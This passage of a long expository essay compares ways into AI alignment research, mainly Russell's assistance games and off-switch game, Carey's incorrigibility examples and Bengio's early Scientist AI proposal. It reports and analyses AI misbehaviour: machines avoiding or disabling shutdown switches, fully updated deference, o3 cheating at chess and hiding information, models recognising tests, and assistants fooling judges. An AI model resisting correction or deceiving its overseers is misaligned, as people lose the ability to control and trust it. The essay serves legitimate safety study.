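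Debate is also a questionable example of an easy problem. Theorists working on it found a serious flaw and repaired part of it, which Bob's toy results would not have suggested. A commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident about both topics, since no theorem rules out either approach and researchers sometimes give up at the first obstacle. Alice may have left too soon. The critic who doubted that anyone knows which parts are hard thought the opposite mistake was common too. He guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with doomed agendas as by choosing easy ones.

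In an exchange with Leo Gao, who works on interpretability, Wentworth said that the most popular work in alignment is bad, and he doubted that it would still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved. Gao replied that popularity is a poor measure of a field's health. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper that set out scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with size and data, yet both turned out to be central to later progress. Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, which he said could plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects. Interpretability is largely experimental, so he can't be objecting to all research that gives visible results.

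His account was factually weak where it blamed the field's choices on recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A commenter with figures from MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Better recruitment also would not remove the selection effect, which depends on what happens to people after they join.

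### An attempt to produce new agendas

Refine directly tested whether people can learn to start from the problem. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran the programme from August to October 2022, and Adam Shimi organised it. Conjecture set out the plan in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which observed that other programmes paired newcomers with established alignment researchers. The newcomers learned quickly but also absorbed their mentors' assumptions about what the problem was. People who tried to work alone got almost no feedback.

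Shimi therefore acted as a general mentor who could criticise any approach and had no agenda of his own to pass on. The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed their assumptions and weaknesses, wrote up the ones they abandoned and tried again. Two had already worked closely with the alignment field, two had thought about alignment independently, and one was fairly new to it.

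Refine aimed to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas, and by Shimi's count none of its five participants met that goal. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more first. Together the participants wrote about 25 posts, and all said they would recommend the programme.

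Shimi blamed the recruitment and the teaching. He had advertised on websites popular with effective altruists and rationalists, so he was never going to attract linguists or sociologists. He also thought participants should have spent the first weeks attacking existing accounts of the alignment problem. But he had come to doubt the aim as well, and he planned no second cohort. Training people to invent agendas, he wrote, leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires.

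Refine was a very small test, with five people over three months, and Shimi had set an unusually high standard. None of the participants was an eminent researcher who had given up an old method, so Refine can't show how such a person would do. It does suggest that avoiding established agendas is not enough to produce a new one. Shimi's diagnosis also suggests looking to people from other disciplines, who would have brought their methods with them.

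### Learning without feedback

Scientists ordinarily correct their mistakes by trying again after a failure. Yudkowsky argues that with an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, the first serious failure would leave no one to try again, so people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can practise on weaker systems, but he expects many problems to appear only in stronger ones. For example, a system would seriously consider overthrowing its operators only once it expected to win. Researchers could stage a similar situation with a weaker model and train the behaviour away, but he expects that fix to break in a system that thinks very differently.

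He also thinks a lack of feedback has already damaged the field. In his view, almost everyone in AI safety chooses problems on which they can appear to succeed, the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, and another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

Models have since begun to misbehave in ways that researchers can study, as o3 did when it cheated at chess. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a new kind of training had cut o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. Researchers found a fault, changed the training and measured the result, which is the feedback Yudkowsky says alignment lacks. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would hold outside tests.

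These cases show that the claim about feedback is too strong as a general statement. Developers now get quick feedback on reward hacking and crude forms of deception, but they still get very little on whether a model that passes every test would behave well if it had a real chance to take control. Yudkowsky guessed, without data, that deception comes about halfway through the order in which alignment problems appear. If he is right, half of the problems will appear only after deception does, so early signs of deception should neither reassure people nor convince them that they have seen the worst.

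In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that powerful AI could deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, that there may be no clear alarm beforehand, and that people will have only one chance with the most dangerous systems. But unlike Yudkowsky, he expects researchers to learn a great deal before then from ordinary experiments and failures. He prefers to work on the hardest difficulties that anyone can state concretely, even if none of them is the whole problem.

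Soares expects much less from experiments. When colleagues told him that he could update his view if language models proved oddly bad at ethical questions, he answered that his theory doesn't predict this, and that people should not expect much more warning than they already have. This makes his theory difficult to test. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint when they use the word "unfalsifiable" in their title, and a commenter replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. Soares may still be right, since some dangers come without warning. But a funder choosing between his view and Christiano's needs to know what evidence each would accept against his own view, and Soares names very little.

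Theorists have the same problem, but worse. Another critic of Wentworth called theoretical alignment research "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's greatest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. A defender of the theorists pointed out that their idealised assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, are standard in mathematics and in machine learning itself. That is true, but an experimenter soon finds out when such an assumption misleads her, and a theorist may not. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, has warned that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

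MIRI, which has worked from the alignment problem longer than anyone else, also made a bad plan. A commenter on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the field, recalled that MIRI spent years planning to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher.

### What eminence predicts

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for doubting eminent outsiders. They proved their talent in fields where good results are easy to recognise, and they may not do equally well where good results are harder to recognise. They chose such fields, perhaps because their talent would be visible there, even though humanity may have needed it elsewhere. Finally, he says alignment needs the ability to notice fatal difficulties without being told about them, which is probably rare in any group. He adds that the outsiders would not know where the real problems lie, and that their funders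 could not tell either.

Scott Aaronson's work at OpenAI fits this account fairly well. He solved a problem that suited his skills, but Sutskever's question about how to define goodness stayed open. Irving and Christiano's debate proposal is a counterexample, because they used complexity theory to think precisely about how a judge could supervise a more capable system. Neither case shows how often eminent people succeed.

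Yudkowsky makes an exception for very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. He writes that in a world likely to survive, half of the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment and made real progress. So he thinks talent in other fields is useful in alignment, and objects mainly to treating reputation as proof of talent. He is slightly more hopeful about separating large rewards for people who have already produced good work from advances for people who might produce it later. But this still requires someone to recognise good work, which he says the field can't do.

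People who want to start from the problem also disagree about who should do it. Wentworth doubts that a doctorate in most technical fields, including machine learning, gives the general skill that one in physics does, and he would like physicists to form a community mostly separate from existing alignment research. Shimi called it a misconception that researchers need to master mathematics and philosophy, and said this belief keeps good people out. One commenter thought the main requirement was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did before special relativity. Another replied that funders would struggle to tell such a person from someone who was simply failing. On that view, a tenured professor has an advantage unrelated to her methods, because she can look unproductive without losing her position.

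Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a Refine participant who later helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, was less polite. His parody of Wentworth's post features a researcher called John who dismisses work he hasn't followed closely.

In the same discussion, a doctoral student in physics asked how to begin, because he feared that a training programme would only teach him to work on easy problems. One person told him to think about minds and AI from scratch, using the tools he already had, and to study the existing field as an anthropologist might study aliens. Others told him to join a programme, accept that his first project might be useless, and learn from people who disagreed with him.

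### Where the two camps part

| Point in dispute | Starting from the problem | Carrying methods over |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities will grow | Quickly at some point, breaking earlier safeguards | Gradually enough for people to find and correct faults |
| What present models can teach | Little about the most dangerous problems | A great deal, if researchers design the tests well |
| Whether partial solutions add up | Only if they would still matter once the rest is solved | Usually, because concrete problems teach general lessons |
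| Who can recognise good work | The few people who understand the hard parts | Expert reviewers, with safety researchers to judge relevance |
| What a newcomer brings | General technical skill, but not a sense of which problems matter | Methods, standards of evidence and knowledge of past mistakes |

Few people agree with one side on everything. One reviewer, looking back at *The Field of AI Alignment* a year later, thought much of what Wentworth condemned was a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve alignment directly.

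For a professor bringing an established method to alignment, the most important disagreement is about how AI abilities will grow. If they grow gradually, a technique that helps with this year's models will probably keep some of its value for the next ones. If Soares is right and they jump suddenly, she needs to know whether her result would still hold, and for most techniques nobody has worked that out.

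## From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was already eminent when he turned to AI safety. He had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and in 1998 he had proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. IRL looked like a natural method for alignment, but Russell and his colleagues found that it did not quite fit and rebuilt it as the assistance game. Their best-known safety result is that a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off. Critics and supporters have both worked out what happens to that result as the machine learns more, which is unusual for an established method.

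### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers who write reward functions by hand often write bad ones. Russell's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Russell defined the task in 2000 as determining the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. With such a method, nobody would have to write the reward function.

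Usually, though, more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. Suppose a commuter walks to the station along the river every morning, although the main road is shorter. She may like the view, dislike traffic noise or want to avoid her old office, and a reward function based on any of these makes the river path the best choice. A machine choosing her route in another city would need to know which one was right. Even a reward function that gives every route the same score fits her behaviour, because no other route scores higher than the one she takes. Ng and Russell, and several later groups, computed the set of reward functions that fitted and chose one by a rule of thumb, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recount in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

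People also make mistakes, and a machine that assumes expert behaviour will read every mistake as a preference. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reproduces the summary of a grant in which Russell's team made this point with cancer. The fact that people have not cured it is no evidence that they don't care about it. A common repair is to assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

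$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto e^{\lambda V(a;\theta)}$$

Here θ stands for what the person wants, V for how good action a is given θ, and λ for how reliably she chooses well. Suppose the river path is better than the road by 1 point under one candidate reward function and by 3 points under another. With λ = 1, she would take the river path on 73% of days under the first and 95% under the second, so ten river walks in a row are about 14 times as likely under the second. If the machine assumes that she never errs, both candidates predict ten out of ten, and it learns nothing about the strength of her preference. If it assumes that she walks at random, it can't learn even which path she prefers. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern, with the best results at an intermediate λ.

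### What had to change for safety

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell's doctoral student, had been working on robot motion planning. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he recalled that at the start of his second year, Russell came back from a year's sabbatical and suggested that they switch entirely to alignment. They began by trying to state the problem formally.

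The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, had recommended $342,727 for Russell's project. According to the technical abstract in Kumar's profile, its core would be "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL. Russell therefore planned to use IRL from the start, but had already concluded that it needed extending.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two flaws in using plain IRL for alignment. The first is that a machine that learns a person's reward function and then maximises it adopts her wants as its own. If it watches her drink coffee every morning, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine a permanent objective of earning reward for her while it learns what she finds rewarding.

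The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone making coffee efficiently doesn't explain the steps, show where the spare beans are or point out what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. A person who wants a machine to learn will do all of these things, even though they take extra time, and the machine should interpret her actions as teaching. It should also be able to ask questions, which an IRL system cannot do because it only observes.

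In *AI*, the slides for a 2016 talk, Russell summarised the new approach in three ideas. The robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and its best source of information about them is human behaviour.

### The assistance game

An assistance game turns these ideas into mathematics. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, who act in a shared world over a series of steps. The original version specifies a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another. It also specifies a set Θ of possible goals, a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. At the start, chance draws a goal θ from Θ. The human sees it and the robot does not.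 Both then try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t; \theta)\right]$$

where s is the state at step t and the two a's are the players' actions. The players share one reward, so they have no conflict of interest, and they differ only in what they know. Hadfield-Menell called this the simplest possible set of assumptions, with fixed preferences and a world that both players can see completely.

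Two partners with different private information usually face an extremely hard planning problem, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because a single planner can solve them by treating θ as a hidden part of the world. This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning under uncertainty. The robot can therefore play optimally while tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ.

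They also proved that an expert demonstration can be a suboptimal strategy for the human. In their example, she wants paperclips and staples, which are worth θ and 1 − θ each. She first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. Had she made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have gained 4.1 later by giving up 0.02 at the start.

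If she makes two staples and the robot makes 90, her total is 92(1 − θ). If they both make an even mixture, it is 51. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55), whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a grid of squares with different rewards. A simulated human steered a robot for half the time, and then the robot acted alone, starting from a random square. When the human acted as an expert, it went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When it acted as a teacher, it visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure. The teachers were programs that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could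 help, but not how well people would teach.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, led by Russell. The center's investigators and collaborators included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and computer scientists from Cornell and Michigan.

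Open Philanthropy's reasons had more to do with recruiting researchers and with Russell's reputation than with IRL. It expected a centre to help researchers learn about safety and perhaps move into it, give those already committed more time to work on it, and make safety a recognised part of machine learning. It also thought Russell was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

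The first suggested research topic was IRL, which would now draw on text and video as well as direct observation. The others were broader, such as how a machine should handle a goal containing a vague term like "health", how human value systems are structured, and how to trade off different people's interests. Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of its technical advisers would consider the centre's reputation reasonably good. That was a cautious forecast for someone it praised so highly, and it concerned the institution rather than any research result.

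### The off-switch game

Russell liked to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to disable its own off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether making the machine uncertain about its goal would remove that reason.

In their game, a robot is considering an action without knowing its value to the human. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or press the off switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

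| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting wins because the human stops the robot only when stopping is better for her, and what is better for her is the robot's whole objective. In general, if U is the action's value and π(U) the probability that she lets it proceed, the robot's incentive to wait is

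$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even when the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

The human may also misjudge. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot earns 10 only when the action is good and she lets it proceed, and loses 20 when the action is bad and she fails to stop it:

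$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-20) = 6 - 14e$$

Waiting is therefore the better choice only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

They used a more realistic rule for human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With moderate noise (β = 10 in their formula), the human would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time, so waiting would be worth about 3.4.

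A machine that is too uncertain underrates its own evidence and makes worse decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and that the harm from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions available. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to make the machine more confident, and an overconfident machine resists correction.

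### When the machine stops deferring

If the robot becomes certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so it gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the human ever errs. If she errs 10% of the time, the robot in the example does better by bypassing her once it is more than about 95% sure that the action is good. The threshold rises to about 99.5% if she errs 1% of the time. A more capable machine will cross such thresholds on more questions, since it learns faster while she still errs about as often.

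The robot defers because the human knows something about her goal that it doesn't. If it can learn this by watching her or reading what people have written, it no longer has a reason to defer. People at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot's only source of information about the goal is whether the human presses the off switch. They conceded that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

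Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so people can still teach it about colour, but nothing they do will make it doubt that they want paperclips.

Defenders reply that a machine that has correctly learned its user's goal has no need to defer, just as a self-driving car is right not to obey a toddler. They say the objection doesn't show that the machine will learn the wrong goal. This is a reasonable reply to a critic who wants machines to obey for ever, but it doesn't help much with the reason people wanted an off switch, which was to protect them if the machine did learn the wrong goal. A machine that has confidently learned the wrong goal treats their protests as human error.

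*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), written with funding from MIRI, turns this worry into a series of small games. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of machines, a programmer's sign error has changed the formula to 2 + 52θ. A faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, which is more than the safe one in either case. It still learns about θ from the human's instructions, but no value of θ would make it choose the safe action.

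The human loses 50 in the 5% of games where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, an average loss of 2.5 over all games. She can never earn more than 2 in a game, so she loses on average. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because a faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey then supposed that the designers hard-wire the machine to shut down whenever someone tells it to. The human can now order the safe action and press the switch if the machine starts to take the risky one. She earns 1 from the 90% of machines that work and 0 from the rest, or 0.9 on average. But this fails if the machine can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because every machine then shuts down, including the ones that work. A shutdown reward equal to what the machine would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers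 the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

So Carey recommends making shutdown depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on an entire prior and reward function being right. The theorem about deference assumes that the rest of the system works, so it doesn't cover the failures an off switch is for. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy, in which the machine obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that a system protected against some errors will still resist correction when it has others.

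Carey's own games show that a hard-wired switch is not enough either, because a machine with the wrong goal may avoid it. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason not to avoid the switch, at least while it can recognise its errors, and the hard-wired switch protects against some of the errors it can't recognise. Using both would make sense, though neither protects against a capable machine that is confidently mistaken and can get around the switch.

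### Making the games playable

For years researchers could study only small assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything the robot knows. They also removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. Even so, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

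Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Russell and Dragan, built a game based on Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant cannot see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the grid and lose one for each incorrect change. The assistant can help dig the foundation with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know much more to help decorate the house.

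Standard reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called PPO, failed to produce a useful assistant. The assistant wasn't given the plan, so its early block placements were usually wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues made it somewhat more active by rewarding only the assistant's own actions, but warned that this reward might lead an assistant to stop the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

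AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Laidlaw and colleagues based it on AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. Such a search requires predictions of what will happen after each move and how much the move is worth, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. So they trained a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next action, suggest moves, and estimate their long-term value, and the search uses these outputs. They tested each assistant on 1,000 houses it had not seen in training, pairing it with a program that imitates human players.

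| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Choosing the simulated human was a research problem. Programs that maximised reward predicted real players badly and built much too fast, finishing 96% or more of a house in five minutes when people finished 42%. The best simulated human combined planning with imitation of recordings from five people. These results matter for the original theory, which began by assuming that the human acts optimally.

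Real players then built the same house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, in random order, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others like it, which nobody had programmed it to do.

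Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not run RLHF in Minecraft because they could not see how a rater would judge a single action, such as one step to the left. So their result shows that assistance games beat imitation in this setting. The players rated the assistant's helpfulness, which leaves open whether it would accept being stopped when it was confident and wrong.

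Two papers from July 2026 examine how hard such games are to play. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who learn to understand each other over many rounds. The number of possible strategy pairs grows very quickly, reaching about 30 billion with just ten possible preferences and five actions for each player. They designed learning algorithms for both players that run in reasonable time. As the number of rounds grows, the players earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

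The guarantee assumes that the human also follows a learning algorithm and that the sequence of preferences does not react to the assistant's actions. It therefore does not cover a person whose preferences change because of the assistant's advice. It also concerns average reward, so thousands of good actions could outweigh a single disastrous one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a robot can solve almost at once. Their example also shows how plain IRL can make a robot impossible to correct. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, which can be called A and B, and have stacked two blocks. If the person wants A, her only good move is to put the next block at the side. If she wants B, the side and the top are equally good. She puts a block at the side. A robot using IRL reasons that this was certain under A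 and had a 50% chance under B, so if its prior for A was b, its posterior is

$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is below 1/3, the posterior stays below one half and the robot completes B. If she puts the block on top instead, the robot assigns probability 1 to her wanting B. So a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from completing B, even though she has done nothing wrong and the robot has calculated correctly.

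Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that she knows it is watching. It infers that a block at the side means A, because someone who wanted B would have made that clear by putting the block on top. This lets her get either shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Other researchers have pointed out that she may not be thinking about the robot at all. If she wants B and puts a block at the side without a second thought, the robot will misread her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot still responds more to what people do than one using plain IRL does. They also acknowledge that in general the planning takes too much computation for a robot to do while it works.

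### Whether human values are a reward function

Every version of the game assumes that what the person wants can be written as some θ. In *The Specification Trap*, a philosophical critique, Spizzirri (2026) rejects this assumption. He starts from David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be the case. Someone might choose A over B out of deep commitment, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the choice would look the same. Assistance games assume a reward function and use data only to estimate it. Spizzirri argues that this doesn't avoid the problem, because the assumption is itself a moral claim in the form of a modelling choice.

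He thinks the claim is false because he agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on a single scale, so using one requires deciding how much liberty is worth how much equality. He adds that an advanced AI would change what the values mean. For example, a system might learn to treat explicit approval as consent, then become so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused.

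Hadfield-Menell accepts part of this. In the 2019 interview he said that preferences are in a sense a fiction, though a useful one for talking about ourselves, and that his θ is perhaps closer to what philosophers call welfare. He defended assuming fixed preferences because it gave him a related problem on which he could make technical progress. That is an honest defence of the model, but it doesn't justify building a powerful system that treats the model as true.

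Spizzirri mainly objects to systems that stop revising their account of human values. The objection still applies to an assistance game, which keeps updating its posterior over θ but never revises the list of possible goals or the form of the reward function. If the right values are not on the list, more evidence only moves probability between wrong answers. Carey's sign-error example shows the same failure in a few lines of arithmetic, which suggests that an engineer should take Spizzirri's objection seriously even without accepting Berlin's view of values.

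### The rebuilt method and the safety problem

Plain IRL infers which reward explains someone's behaviour. Safety requires knowing how a machine should act for someone whose goal it doesn't fully know, which is the problem the assistance game models. Russell's group kept the idea of inferring a reward but dropped the assumptions that the machine only observes and that the expert ignores it, which is good evidence that they were choosing methods to fit the problem. The most troublesome assumption in assistance games is that the true goal is among those the machine considers. This is usually close enough to true for ordinary misunderstandings, such as a wall built too tall, but the off-switch conclusion that matters for safety depends on it.

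It is harder to say whether Russell would have chosen this question without IRL. His grant proposal named IRL in advance, but it also promised to use rational metareasoning and bounded optimality, two of his older interests, which concern how a reasoner should use limited time. Kumar lists three early publications from the grant. They introduced the cooperative game, studied how a robot can infer a human partner's goal, and made tree search more efficient, a topic that would suit any planning conference. On the other hand, Hadfield-Menell said that Russell, his adviser, had suggested dropping their previous direction, and Russell has argued that AI as a whole should re-examine its aims. Hadfield-Menell also told AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, in 2021 that some of the motivation for the cooperative game paper, about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals, could not have got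 through peer review in 2015.

Robotics has clearly influenced the experiments. The first players were a human and a robot on a grid, Laidlaw's assistant places blocks, and the Princeton paper is about a robot building a shape. Physical tasks are practical because a researcher can check whether the house matches the plan. They also avoid the hardest cases for alignment, in which a machine gives advice that nobody can check. The centre's founding topics don't mention robots, and the theory applies to any assistant, so the preference for robots seems to come more from habit and convenience than from the problem's requirements.

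Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said that building one with current technology would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough for systems that could pose such a threat. He thought the theory could show where to invest, above all in estimating that uncertainty.

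None of the papers discussed here reports a deployed language model trained through an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues still described this as future work in 2025. In their proposal, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This would reward the assistant for asking questions when a request was unclear. The assistant would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would have the task description, but a sufficiently capable assistant might learn to fool the judge instead. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest tests that the simulated user cannot see, so that the assistant has a reason to find bugs nobody has noticed.

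## From causal and probabilistic modelling to Scientist AI

The machine in an assistance game has a goal but is uncertain about its details. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, instead wants to build a capable AI system with no goals of its own. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, introduced him in 2026 as the most cited living scientist in any field. When he turned to AI safety in 2023, he proposed using methods that he and his students had developed for other purposes. By 2026 he had kept the aim of those methods but redesigned most of the system around it.

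### Sampling hypotheses, finding causes and reasoning slowly

Bayes' rule is hard to apply exactly because a computer has to add up a term for every possible hypothesis. For example, the hypotheses might be causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> different graphs.

Generative flow networks, which Bengio's group in Montreal introduced in 2021, avoid that sum. A flow network builds an object in steps, such as a graph one arrow at a time. Its developers train it to produce each finished object x with a probability proportional to a score R(x):

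$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}$$

Generative flow networks are named by analogy with water flowing through pipes. Each half-built graph is a junction where inflow must equal outflow, and the pipe to a finished graph must carry an amount equal to that graph's score. Training adjusts the network until the flows balance, which avoids computing the sum of the scores over all graphs. If the score is a hypothesis's prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, the network samples hypotheses from the posterior.

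Suppose three graphs have scores of 6, 3 and 1. A well-trained flow network produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a network to produce the first every time. Someone who wants one good answer can ignore the third graph, but it matters if it is the only one that predicts an accident.

Bengio also worked on learning causal structure from data. Data on lighters, smoking and lung cancer, for example, fit two explanations equally well. Smoking may cause cancer and also lead people to carry lighters, or carrying a lighter may lead people to smoke, which then causes cancer. More observations of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but confiscating every lighter could, because it would reduce smoking only if the second is right. Bengio thought a network that had learned the right causes would also handle unfamiliar situations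 better, because the mechanisms stay the same when the circumstances change.

His other interest was deliberate reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (system 1) from slow, step-by-step thinking (system 2). Neural networks were good at the first, and Bengio had spent several years trying to get them to do the second.

### An AI that proposes theories and does not act

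Bengio's May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists* proposed combining these lines of work. His AI Scientist would read everything available and generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. It would resemble a theoretical physicist who never runs an experiment. Bengio argued that it could help with medicine or climate change without anyone having to solve alignment, because it would not act in the world. He suggested that governments ban powerful autonomous systems until someone proved them safe.

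He cited four recent papers as steps towards doing Bayesian inference with large neural networks. Two were his own and used generative flow networks, one of them to infer causal graphs. He left open how to train such networks efficiently, but thought system 2 reasoning in the human brain might offer ideas. So in 2023 he was carrying over an existing method, and his own recent papers were the evidence that it could work.

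The proposal included a second network that would learn from the first how to answer questions. Bengio called it the AI Agent, because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its answers. He considered the theory generator the safest kind of AI, but most users would want the network that answers questions.

### A cautious guardrail

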